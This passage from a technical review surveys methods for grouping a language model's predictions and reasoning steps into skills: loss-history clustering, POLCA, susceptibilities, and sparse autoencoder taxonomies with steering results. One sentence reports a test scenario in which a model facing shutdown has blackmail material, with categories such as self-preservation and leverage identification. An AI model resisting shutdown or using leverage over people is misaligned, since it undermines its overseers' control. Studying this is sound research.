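Each example in the task is a shuffled list of five statements about letters that stand for 0 or 1, followed by a question about one of the letters. A shorter version would be "c = b, a = 1, b = not a. What is c?" To answer, the model has to work out a, then b, then c. Chen and colleagues defined each example's skill by the queried letter's place in this chain, so a question about a needs the first skill and a question about c needs the third. All the examples look much the same, so they are a hard test for any feature based on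 the text.

Chen and colleagues ran k-means with five clusters on 500 examples, 100 for each skill, using five sets of features. Four sets were embeddings. Two came from the model before it had trained on the task, one from the model afterwards, and one from Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose embedding model. For the fifth set, they trained the model ten times, each time on a different random mixture of the skills, and recorded the loss on every example at 120 points during each run, which gave 1,200 losses per example.

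| Features given to k-means | Examples grouped by the right skill |
|---|---|
| Losses over ten training runs | 61.0% ± 1.6 |
| Trained model's embedding, last token | 38.4% ± 0.8 |
| Original model's embedding, average of tokens | 25.2% ± 1.1 |
| Original model's embedding, last token | 24.8% ± 0.5 |
| Sentence-BERT embedding | 23.9% ± 0.7 |

Random guessing would score 20 per cent. If the researchers matched clusters to skills in the way that gave the best score, as is usual, random groups of this size would score roughly 24 per cent. So clustering the general embeddings probably did no better than chance. Training on the task put some information about the skills into the model's embeddings, but the loss histories held much more of it.

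Loss histories work because a model tends to improve on all the examples of one skill at about the same time. The changing mixtures probably helped too, because the model might learn two skills at the same time in one run but at different times in another run that had more examples of one than of the other.

Even so, clustering on the best features put 39 per cent of the examples in the wrong group, on a task with only five skills. The task's designers also defined the "true" skills themselves. Chen and colleagues found that practice on the second letter in the chain helped with the fourth, but practice on the third made almost no difference, though one would expect it to help. The model may therefore divide the task differently from its designers, which may explain some of the 39 per cent.

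For real text, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether the groups are useful. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in two models' activations on the same pool of mathematical solutions. This isn't clustering, but it tests a similar choice of features. The directions differed between the models. For example, both models had a direction with symbolic calculus at one end, but in Llama3-8B the other end was conceptual reasoning about things like graphs, and in Qwen2.5-3B it was proofs about strategies in games. A text embedding could not have shown this difference, because it would be the same for both models.

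Kang and colleagues then chose training examples that lay far along the most promising direction. This improved the models' scores by up to 20 per cent on one mathematics test and 41 per cent on a harder one, and worked better than choosing examples by human-defined skills. The result is good evidence that activations contain useful information about how a model will learn, but weaker evidence that the directions represent skills, since a direction could pick out helpful examples for another reason, such as their style.

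### Loss histories split by direction

A single loss history combines everything that helped with a prediction. To give the hundreds digit of 367 + 251, for example, a model must add 3 and 2 and carry a 1 from the tens. If it learns these two skills at different times, the history will contain both improvements, and clustering may group the example by the larger one.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate these improvements with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). During training, a model's weights move through a space with one dimension per weight. POLCA divides each movement into parts along chosen directions and calculates how much each part changed the loss on each example. For example $x$, direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, the main term is

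$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \; \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how sensitive the loss on $x$ is to movement along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. The running total over training is the example's projected loss history for that direction.

The directions come from the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. At regular points in training, Kangaslahti and colleagues add the direction of steepest curvature at right angles to those already chosen. They later discard any direction along which the average loss went up, because steep directions often reflect oscillation of the weights rather than learning. Then they cluster the histories for each direction separately with HDBSCAN, a density-based method. An example can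 therefore belong to different clusters along different directions, so the method doesn't assume that each prediction uses a single skill.

One test of POLCA used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering on the plain loss history recovered the position of each digit quite well but did not find carrying. In its best cluster for carrying, 51.4 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. That is barely better than picking tokens at random, because with random digits a carry reaches the tens place in 45 per cent of sums and the hundreds place in 49.5 per cent. In POLCA's best cluster, 97.3 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, and it contained about 74 per cent of all the carries, excluding tokens that HDBSCAN had marked as outliers.

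This comparison somewhat favours POLCA. Plain loss gives one clustering, while POLCA gives one for each of up to 50 directions, and the reported figure is for the best cluster from any of them. The team also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. But finding carrying did not require searching many directions, since the second alone gave a cluster in which 90 per cent of the tokens involved a carry.

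Much of the benefit comes from splitting the history at all, whichever directions are used. With random directions, the best cluster still reached 90.2 per cent, although it contained fewer of the carries (about 66 per cent). The Hessian directions were much better at finding late learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted the clusters in which progress sped up most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5 per cent of clusters with the Hessian directions, 3.1 per cent with random ones and none with plain loss.

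The team also ran POLCA on a model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple description in terms of parts of speech. One such cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. There is no list of true skills to compare the clusters with. The labelling procedure used only the target token and the three before it, so it could identify only short grammatical patterns. The clusters it could not label may contain other kinds of skill.

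### Susceptibilities

Loss histories require a record of the model's training. Susceptibilities need only the finished model and some text. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, borrow the idea from physics, where researchers shine light on a material and work out its structure from the frequencies it absorbs. Their version of shining a light is to make one prediction slightly more common in the training data, and they ask how each component of the model, such as an attention head, would respond. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.)

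Retraining the model for every prediction would be far too expensive. Instead, they shift the trained weights slightly at random, many times over, and record which quantities rise and fall together. For a component $C$, and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ is a set of shifted weights, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on this one token, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over all tokens. The component's observable, $\phi_C(w)$, is how much the average loss rises when only the weights in $C$ shift. The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

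Suppose three random shifts to an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on a closing bracket minus the average loss is 0, 0.3 and 0.6 after the same shifts. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. It is negative because damaging this head raises the loss on the bracket more than the average loss. For a comma, the loss minus the average is 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and the susceptibility is about +0.007 because the damage raises its loss less than the average. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components in their main model, which gives 32 features for each prediction, far fewer than a gradient provides.

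The shifts are not plain noise. Gordon and colleagues draw the weights from a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

where $w^*$ is the trained weights. The second term keeps the samples close to the trained model. The first makes weights with a high loss unlikely, so the samples spread along directions that leave the model working well. The constants $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each term.

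The loss on a token minus the average loss is zero when averaged over all tokens, so the susceptibilities also average to zero. If one prediction gets a small extra share $\epsilon$ of the data and the original data is scaled down to a share of $1-\epsilon$, the model's overall response is the weighted average of the susceptibilities, $(1-\epsilon)\cdot 0 + \epsilon\,\chi_{xy}$. The response to making a prediction more common in the training data is therefore proportional to its susceptibility $\chi_{xy}$.

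### Why similar predictions should lie close together

Gordon and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect clusters. They consider a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every token, where each entry is the probability that the token follows the context. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this table into simple patterns, which they call modes. Each mode pairs a kind of context with a kind of continuation.

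Their toy example is text that ends in a full stop, where the next token is either a capitalised word or a new line. It has two modes: the usual mix of the two continuations, and the contrast between them. A context that always leads to a new line has a large weight on the contrast mode, while a context that could lead to either has no weight on it.

Covariances add up, so the susceptibility of a prediction is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

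$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The weight $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depends only on the data and measures how well the context fits context pattern $\alpha$ and the token fits continuation pattern $\beta$. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns and is the same for every prediction. The term $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights and similar susceptibilities.

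Neighbouring predictions may have little in common, even though predictions made for similar reasons should be neighbours. The difference between two predictions is $\sum (s_{\alpha\beta} - s'_{\alpha\beta})\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}$, which is small when the weights agree but also when the model hardly responds to the patterns on which they disagree. Gordon and colleagues see this as useful, since it means that clusters reflect the distinctions the model has learned. But differences can also easily cancel out with only 32 features. The claim that each cluster corresponds to a dominant mode remains a hypothesis, because computing the modes of real text would require the full table of probabilities, which is unknown.

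### From 780,000 predictions to 510 clusters

The main experiment used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Gordon and colleagues took 780,000 predictions, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems.

The first principal component of the raw susceptibilities held 71 per cent of their variation, because the model's components tended to respond strongly or weakly together. Left in place, it would have dominated the distances between predictions and sorted them mainly by the overall strength of the response. Gordon and colleagues therefore standardised each feature and then subtracted each prediction's average across its 32 features, which left the pattern of which model components responded more than others.

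They then linked each prediction to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer pairs, and looked for groups with low conductance. The conductance of a group $S$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\bigl(\mathrm{vol}(S),\ \mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\bigr)}$$

where $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of links between the group and everything outside it, and $\mathrm{vol}(S)$ is the total weight of all the links of its members. If the members' links add up to 100 and links worth 10 lead outside, the conductance is 0.1. Random groups have a conductance close to 1.

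To find such groups, the program picks a random prediction and simulates a walk along the links, occasionally returning to the start. It ranks the other predictions by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. If the group includes more than 99 per cent of the predictions the walk reached, the starting point was in the dense middle of the data, and the program sets that whole region aside. It also rejects groups with fewer than 20 members. It repeats the process until hardly any predictions are left.

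The method found 510 clusters, averaging 976 members each, which together contain about 64 per cent of the predictions. The rest were isolated points or part of the dense middle, and the method does not categorise them. The number of clusters depends on thresholds the researchers set, though they report that reasonable changes to the settings made little difference.

The clusters often separated identical tokens by their function. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from those used to mark italics, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Other clusters grouped different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the names of months and seasons. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters, some chosen at random and the others because they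 were interesting. In seven clusters, including all those chosen at random, more than 90 per cent of the sampled members fitted the label. In only one did fewer than 75 per cent fit.

But the 510 clusters don't represent 510 different patterns. At least four are for the word "and", with labels such as "after commas and list items" and "after comma in scientific/technical lists". These may reflect real differences in how the model makes the prediction, or they could equally be parts of one group that the algorithm split.

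Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with different features, removing the loss term from the distribution so that the shifts became random noise, and kept the clustering method the same. They found 288 clusters, which were smaller on average and contained a narrower range of tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. They acknowledge that no clear measure of cluster quality exists, so more and bigger clusters don't prove that the features are better. The quotation marks are more convincing evidence, because anyone can check the difference between opening and closing marks.

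### What a 50 per cent match can show

Gordon and colleagues also checked their clusters against sparse autoencoder latents. No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones that other researchers had trained on three middle layers of the 70-million-weight model. A latent counted as active on a prediction if its value was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values over the surrounding 60 tokens. A latent matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80 per cent of the cluster's sampled members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match.

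The match rate measures agreement between the two methods, not accuracy, because neither provides a true list of the model's patterns. Agreement is still useful evidence because latents come from activations, while susceptibilities come from shifts in the weights. If both methods pick out "True" and "False" as answers to mathematics problems, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one procedure. For that cluster, the matching latent was active on 90 per cent of members and on only 0.2 per cent of tokens from other clusters.

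Other matches are weaker evidence for the clusters. All four "and" clusters match the same latent, which may just respond to the word "and". If so, the match supports an "and" pattern but not its division into four. One third-layer latent matches three clusters: the variable name "v" in mathematics problems, the LaTeX command "usepackage", and separators in Enron email addresses. These have nothing obvious in common, so the latent and the clusters are unlikely to represent the same category.

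Chance matches are also possible, because the search covered three autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. Gordon and colleagues guard against this by measuring how often each matching latent is active on other clusters, which is usually less than 5 per cent of the time. This rules out latents that are active nearly everywhere. A harder test would be to create groups that each contain every occurrence of one common word and count how many match a latent. If about half did, the 50.8 per cent would mostly reflect both methods' ability to tell one word from another.

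Unmatched clusters are no easier to interpret. A cluster might lack a match because it is an artefact, because the relevant latent is in another layer, because the larger model handles the pattern differently, or because several latents cover the cluster between them and none reaches 80 per cent. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several latents are normally active on each token, while their method puts each prediction in only one cluster. The individual matches, with their rates of activity inside and outside the cluster, are therefore more informative than the overall percentage.

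### Larger models and the cost of each method

Gordon and colleagues next tested whether the clusters were specific to Pythia-14M, a very small model. They computed susceptibilities for the same predictions in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters among the new neighbours. It stayed well below 1 in every model. This makes it unlikely that the clusters are specific to Pythia-14M, though doing better than random groups is a weak test. A group that contains mostly one word would probably have low conductance in any language model.

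When run from scratch on the larger models, the same algorithm found only 241 to 358 clusters, most of them patterns already seen in Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method seems to lose sensitivity as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this happens because sampling the weights becomes harder, distances become noisier with more features (410 for the two largest models), and responses to many patterns blur together.

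The other methods have had even smaller trials.

| Method | Features for one prediction | Size of models (weights) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (Michaud and colleagues) | One number per weight in the main layers | 19 million and 33 million | A few hours on one processor for 10,000 tokens |
| Loss histories (Chen and colleagues) | 1,200 losses | 125 million | Ten training runs |
| POLCA (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | One loss history per direction | 9 million and 40 million | Hessian directions and frequent saved copies of the model |
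| Susceptibilities (Gordon and colleagues) | 32 to 410 covariances | 14 million to 1.4 billion | Up to five days on 16 to 40 processors |

The gradient method takes little compute at this size but scales badly. Each gradient gets longer as the model grows, and the number of pairs to compare rises with the square of the number of tokens. For 10,000 tokens and 19 million weights, the gradients already contain about 190 billion numbers. Michaud and colleagues call their method "neither very principled nor scalable".

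POLCA may scale further, since random directions take almost no compute to generate and revealed carrying almost as well as the Hessian ones. It would still need many copies of the model saved during training, which developers of large models rarely publish. Loss histories need these copies too, and Chen and colleagues' version also requires repeating the training ten times. For a finished model, outside researchers are left with gradients and susceptibilities. Both require the model's weights, so neither works on a model offered only through a website or programming interface.

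## Reasoning steps grouped by sentence activations

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words and may include plans, calculations and restarts after mistakes. People can read a trace but not the computation behind each token, so researchers first studied traces by looking for kinds of step they had chosen in advance. More recently, some have grouped the steps by the model's activations instead.

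### Lists drawn up by hand

The best-known list, from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), has four entries. The researchers wanted to know why two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by such different amounts after the same training. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train both on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

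The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits for the training to strengthen. They looked for four:

- verification, or checking results systematically
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

They chose these four behaviours because they depart from the straight-line reasoning common in language models, resemble the way people solve such problems, and are easy to identify in text. They call the list "not exhaustive". Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama.

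Experiments support the list. Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that displayed chosen behaviours, and reinforcement learning then improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, while examples with empty or placeholder reasoning left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent. But every set of examples that displayed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so there is much less evidence that the other three help on their own. The experiments also could not show whether some unlisted behaviour matters just as much.

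Later users have adjusted the list by judgement. *AALC* (2025), a study of shorter reasoning, replaced backward chaining with "enumeration" on the grounds that backward chaining is less relevant to mathematics. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) kept all four but added rules for borderline cases. For instance, if a model finds an error and changes course, only the check counts as verification, and the change of course counts as backtracking.

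*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of categories to study which sentences of a trace influence the answer. The eight categories are problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission. The paper divides traces into sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 20 traces of hard mathematics problems. Active computation made up 32.7 per cent of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1, plan generation 15.5 and uncertainty management 14.0.

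To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, counting only the cases where the replacement had a different meaning from the original. Sentences that made plans or managed uncertainty changed the answer more than sentences that did computation or retrieved facts. When they instead interrupted the trace after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, computation seemed to matter most. They prefer the first measure because an earlier plan may already have made a calculation inevitable.

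A hand-made list also depends heavily on the task. *Thought Branches* (2025) drew its categories from more than 100 traces of a test scenario in which a model faces shutdown and has material for blackmail. The categories include "self preservation" and "leverage identification", which a list made for algebra problems would be unlikely to contain.

### A sparse autoencoder with very few latents

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such prior choices. They studied nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using traces that contained 430,122 sentences. The traces came from 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The method has five steps.

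1. Split each trace into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
2. Average the activations of each sentence's tokens at one layer, which gives one list of numbers, $x$, per sentence.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, with only 5 to 50 latents.
4. Sort the sentences by the latents they activate most strongly.
5. For each latent, show a language model (o4-mini) the 100 sentences that activate it most and 100 random sentences from the same cluster, and ask for a title and a description.

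The autoencoder is of a type called top-k:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Venhoff and colleagues used $k = 3$. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. It needs no sparsity penalty because TopK already limits the number of active latents.

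Most sparse autoencoders have thousands of latents, but this one has so few that it becomes a clustering method. If it could use only one latent per sentence, always at the same strength, every sentence with the same latent would get the same $\hat{x}$. That $\hat{x}$ would act as a cluster centre, and the total error would be the k-means sum. In practice, the strengths vary and up to three latents combine, so a cluster contains sentences that vary along the same few directions. Venhoff and colleagues call this subspace clustering.

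Many of the resulting categories are familiar. The taxonomy for the smallest model has ten. Four of them, "Arithmetic Computation", "Stating Known Equations", "Action Step Specification" and "Answer Declarations", closely resemble Bogdan and colleagues' categories of computation, fact retrieval, planning and final answer, respectively.

At least nine of the ten have nothing to do with checking or backtracking. Such a small model may rarely do either, since the taxonomies for some other models include labels such as "Metacognitive Self-Prompts". But the training also favours common and distinctive sentence types, because they account for most of the reconstruction error, regardless of how much they matter to the answer. In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, uncertainty management made up 14 per cent of sentences but had some of the largest effects.

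### What the sentence, the layer and the dictionary size assume

Venhoff and colleagues state the hypotheses built into their design. The number of latents (the dictionary size) represents how many kinds of reasoning they expect a model to use, and $k$ represents how many of those kinds a single sentence can combine. An autoencoder with 15 latents will return at most 15 categories, whatever the data.

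The sentences may not fall into separate groups. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averaged gpt-oss-20b's activations over each sentence in the same way and compared several clustering methods. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, labelled 77.1 per cent of the sentences as noise. The researchers chose k-means for their main analysis, partly because it puts every sentence in a cluster. Density is hard to estimate with many features (they used 100), so HDBSCAN may have labelled too many sentences as noise. But if most sentences lie between the dense regions, a taxonomy that covers all of them partly divides them for convenience.

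Averaging activations over a sentence assumes that the sentence mainly does one thing, but some sentences do several. For example, "Wait, that gives 14, so let's multiply first" contains a check, a change of course and a plan. Using single tokens still seems worse for grouping reasoning steps. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested whether latents could still detect backtracking in passages that no longer contained verbal cues to it. A sparse autoencoder trained on averages over chunks of text detected 66 per cent of these passages, while two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5 per cent.

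Venhoff and colleagues tried six layers, spread evenly through each model, and used the layers' scores to help choose one. Using a single layer assumes that it contains all the distinctions of interest, but a model could well represent the subject of a sentence in one layer and its purpose in another.

The choice of questions also matters. MMLU-Pro includes law, and one category for the smallest model is "Legal Findings and Conclusions". Its top example only restates the facts of a case, in which a buyer has sued a seller for breach of warranty and the seller has asked a lawyer for advice. It contains no finding or conclusion, so the latent may simply respond to legal subject matter.

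The naming step could easily hide this. Venhoff and colleagues told o4-mini that the sentences formed a cluster because of their similar role in the reasoning, and asked it to identify their "precise cognitive function". They argue that naming doesn't bring back prior assumptions, because the autoencoder has already formed the groups. This is true of group membership, but their prompt is still based on the assumption that every group has a function to name.

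### Three scores and two checks

To compare taxonomies, Venhoff and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produce three scores.

Consistency measures whether a category's description identifies the right sentences. Given the category's title and description, the model classifies each sentence in a mixed set as belonging to the category or not. The score is the F1 averaged over categories.

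Completeness measures how well sentences fit their assigned categories. The model rates each fit from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescale the result to a range of 0 to 1. A taxonomy that lacks an important category should score lower, because sentences that belong in that category will be assigned to others that fit them poorly.

Independence measures whether the categories differ. The model rates the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair of descriptions, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For $n$ categories, the score is the share of pairs below 0.5:

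$$\text{independence} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[s_{ij} < 0.5]$$

The overall score is the average of the three. The researchers ran a grid search over the six layers and ten dictionary sizes for each of the nine models, 540 combinations in all. Scores rose with the number of categories, but extra categories added little beyond an "elbow" at 10 to 20. The elbow could come earlier for individual models, and the final taxonomies have 5 to 15 categories.

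These scores all depend on a language model's judgement, so the team compared it with a person's. Agreement on the taxonomy scores was about 0.45 to 0.52, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It was at least 0.8 for clearly defined categories. The model's judgement is therefore reasonable for obvious cases but fairly unreliable for the rest.

A person also labelled the 15 categories of one model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, without seeing the language model's labels. Venhoff and colleagues report that 14 of the 15 labels matched, eight exactly and six only partially. The person tended to describe the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") where the language model described a kind of reasoning ("Applying Known Formulas"). The researchers think the language model captured the higher-level mechanism, but it may just have given the kind of answer the prompt requested.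 One could check by testing whether the latent also activates when Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B applies known formulas in another subject, such as economics.

The second check was for stability, because large sparse autoencoders often learn different latents when only the random seed changes. Venhoff and colleagues trained the 15-latent autoencoder for the same model with five seeds and paired up the latents from every two runs. They counted a pair as matched if the cosine similarity of the two directions was above 0.7. On average, 93.3 per cent matched, with a range from 80 to 100.

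This is encouraging, but it needs a baseline. The researchers had first tried to measure independence by the cosine similarity between different latents of the same autoencoder, but gave up because the values were nearly always close to 1. If that was also true here, many mismatched latents would pass the 0.7 threshold. Some categories also seem to overlap, since this model's taxonomy includes both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps".

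### Steering base models with the categories

The categories could have clear descriptions and still have no effect on what a model does. To test for an effect, Venhoff and colleagues tried to use the categories to turn a base model (a language model before reasoning training) into something like a reasoning model. They steered the base model, which means they added a direction to its activations while it ran.

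1. They ran the base model over text written by the reasoning model, and marked the tokens where the base model would have written something else.
2. At each marked token, they fed the reasoning model's activations to the autoencoder and took the strongest latent as the category.
3. They trained one vector for each category, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model produce the reasoning model's token.
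4. On new problems, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, the autoencoder picks a category and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The vectors are new directions, not the latents themselves. A latent captures variation in the activations, but it isn't necessarily the direction that changes behaviour.

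The result is the share of the gap between the two models that steering recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 97.2 per cent. Steering raised the base model's score to 95.5 per cent, which closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the two models.

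The nine reasoning models differ in their training. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the R1-Distill models with distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate text written by a stronger model. QwQ-32B was trained with both. The table averages recovery over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
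| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% |

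Venhoff and colleagues report averages of roughly 76 per cent for reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distillation. The distillation average appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion weights, where both kinds of model started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores. Steering raised the base model's score by about 20 percentage points with the categories from reinforcement learning and by about 6 with those from distillation.

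Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it mainly teaches the model when to use abilities it already has, and steering can bring those abilities out in the base model. A distilled model copies a teacher that may reason in ways the base model can't, and steering can't bring out abilities the base model lacks. Larger base models would already have more of the teacher's abilities, which fits the higher recovery for the larger distilled models.

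The researchers also acknowledge that their method of training vectors may work badly for distilled models. The categories used in steering give this some support. For R1-Distill-14B, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for about 99 per cent of the steered tokens on two of the tests, leaving almost no role for calculation, which is odd for mathematics problems. The autoencoder learned from sentence averages, so it may classify single tokens poorly in this model. This can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-1.5B used a wider spread of categories and still recovered nothing.

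Ablations on two of the reinforcement-learning models show that the choice of category matters. Steering recovered about 77 per cent of the gap with the full method, between 20 and 28 per cent with randomly chosen categories, and a negative share with random directions. But almost any grouping might show such a drop, because the training fits each vector to its own group of tokens. A stricter control would train vectors for another grouping, such as k-means clusters or the eight categories of Bogdan and colleagues, and test whether these recovered less.

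Venhoff and colleagues say the taxonomies for the two kinds of model scored about equally well, so they attribute the difference in recovery to the vectors. But to display the grid search, they rescaled the scores within each model, giving each model's best setting a 1 and its worst a 0. The rescaled scores show which settings suit a given model, but they can't really be used to judge whether one model's taxonomy is better than another's.

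Even if the scores had been comparable, equal quality would not have predicted equal recovery. The three scores depend only on sentences and descriptions, so they can show that a language model recognises the categories and can tell them apart, but not what happens when someone changes the activations. Low recovery also doesn't make a taxonomy wrong. "Metacognitive Self-Prompts" could accurately describe what a distilled model writes even if adding one vector can't make its base model do the same.

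### Larger dictionaries and the word "wait"

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on reasoning steps. Its method, RISE, splits the trace at a separator symbol and represents each step by the activations at that symbol instead of an average. The autoencoder has 2,048 latents. The main experiments used R1-Distill-1.5B and its answers to 500 mathematics problems.

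The 2,048 latents were too many to read as a taxonomy, so Zhang and colleagues used human-chosen categories. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and the researchers found the latents most active for each label. On a UMAP map of the latents' directions, those for reflection and backtracking lay in compact regions, while those for other steps were scattered. Each point on the map is a latent, not a reasoning step, and only the directions came from unlabelled data.

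Zhang and colleagues also computed silhouette scores for these groups at every layer. Separation was generally better in later layers, with a slight dip near the end. Reflection and backtracking were much closer to each other than to the other steps. They rescaled the scores across layers, so the results show which layers separate the groups best but not how well.

Without steering, the model produced 90.5 reflection steps on a set of competition problems. Suppressing the reflection direction reduced this to 58.6 at the strongest setting, and amplifying it raised the number to 166.9. The same directions changed the amount of reflection and backtracking on science and logic questions, although the autoencoder was trained only on mathematics.

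It is harder to tell whether the direction represents reflection or just the words that go with it. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with a keyword search that treated phrases such as "wait" and "verify" as signs of reflection and "alternatively" as a sign of backtracking. The two agreed on more than 85 per cent of steps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a latent can separate reasoning from other text just by responding to such cues. Steering doesn't resolve this, because a model made to write "wait" more often will probably go on to re-check something, as that is what usually follows the word. Passages without the cues, as in *Beyond Token Scale*, would be a better test.

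Even the word "wait" may belong to more than one category. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) clustered tokens by their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and by how that entropy changed over time. The three resulting groups were named execution, logic and thinking, in order of rising entropy. The paper found that "Wait" with a capital usually opens a sentence as a stock transition, while "wait" in the middle of a sentence tends to be a spontaneous correction with higher entropy. A keyword search that ignores capitals would count both as reflection.

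Zhang and colleagues also used entropy to look for confidence, a behaviour that is hard to define by keywords. They searched for latents whose directions lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and called the result a confidence vector. On the competition problems, steering with it reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Correct answers fell from seven to six out of 30, which is too small a change to mean much. They had decided to look for confidence before using the autoencoder to find directions that produced it, although they present this as the discovery of a new behaviour.

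They also found that, in the middle and later layers, the latents most active in answers under 1,000 tokens were distinct from those most active in answers over 8,000. Clusters of reasoning steps might therefore partly reflect the length of the answer, much as length dominated the four agent runs. A step's position in the trace could have a similar effect. To control for position, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* compared the sentence in which the model commits to an action with another sentence at a matching position.

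### Criteria that a language model proposes

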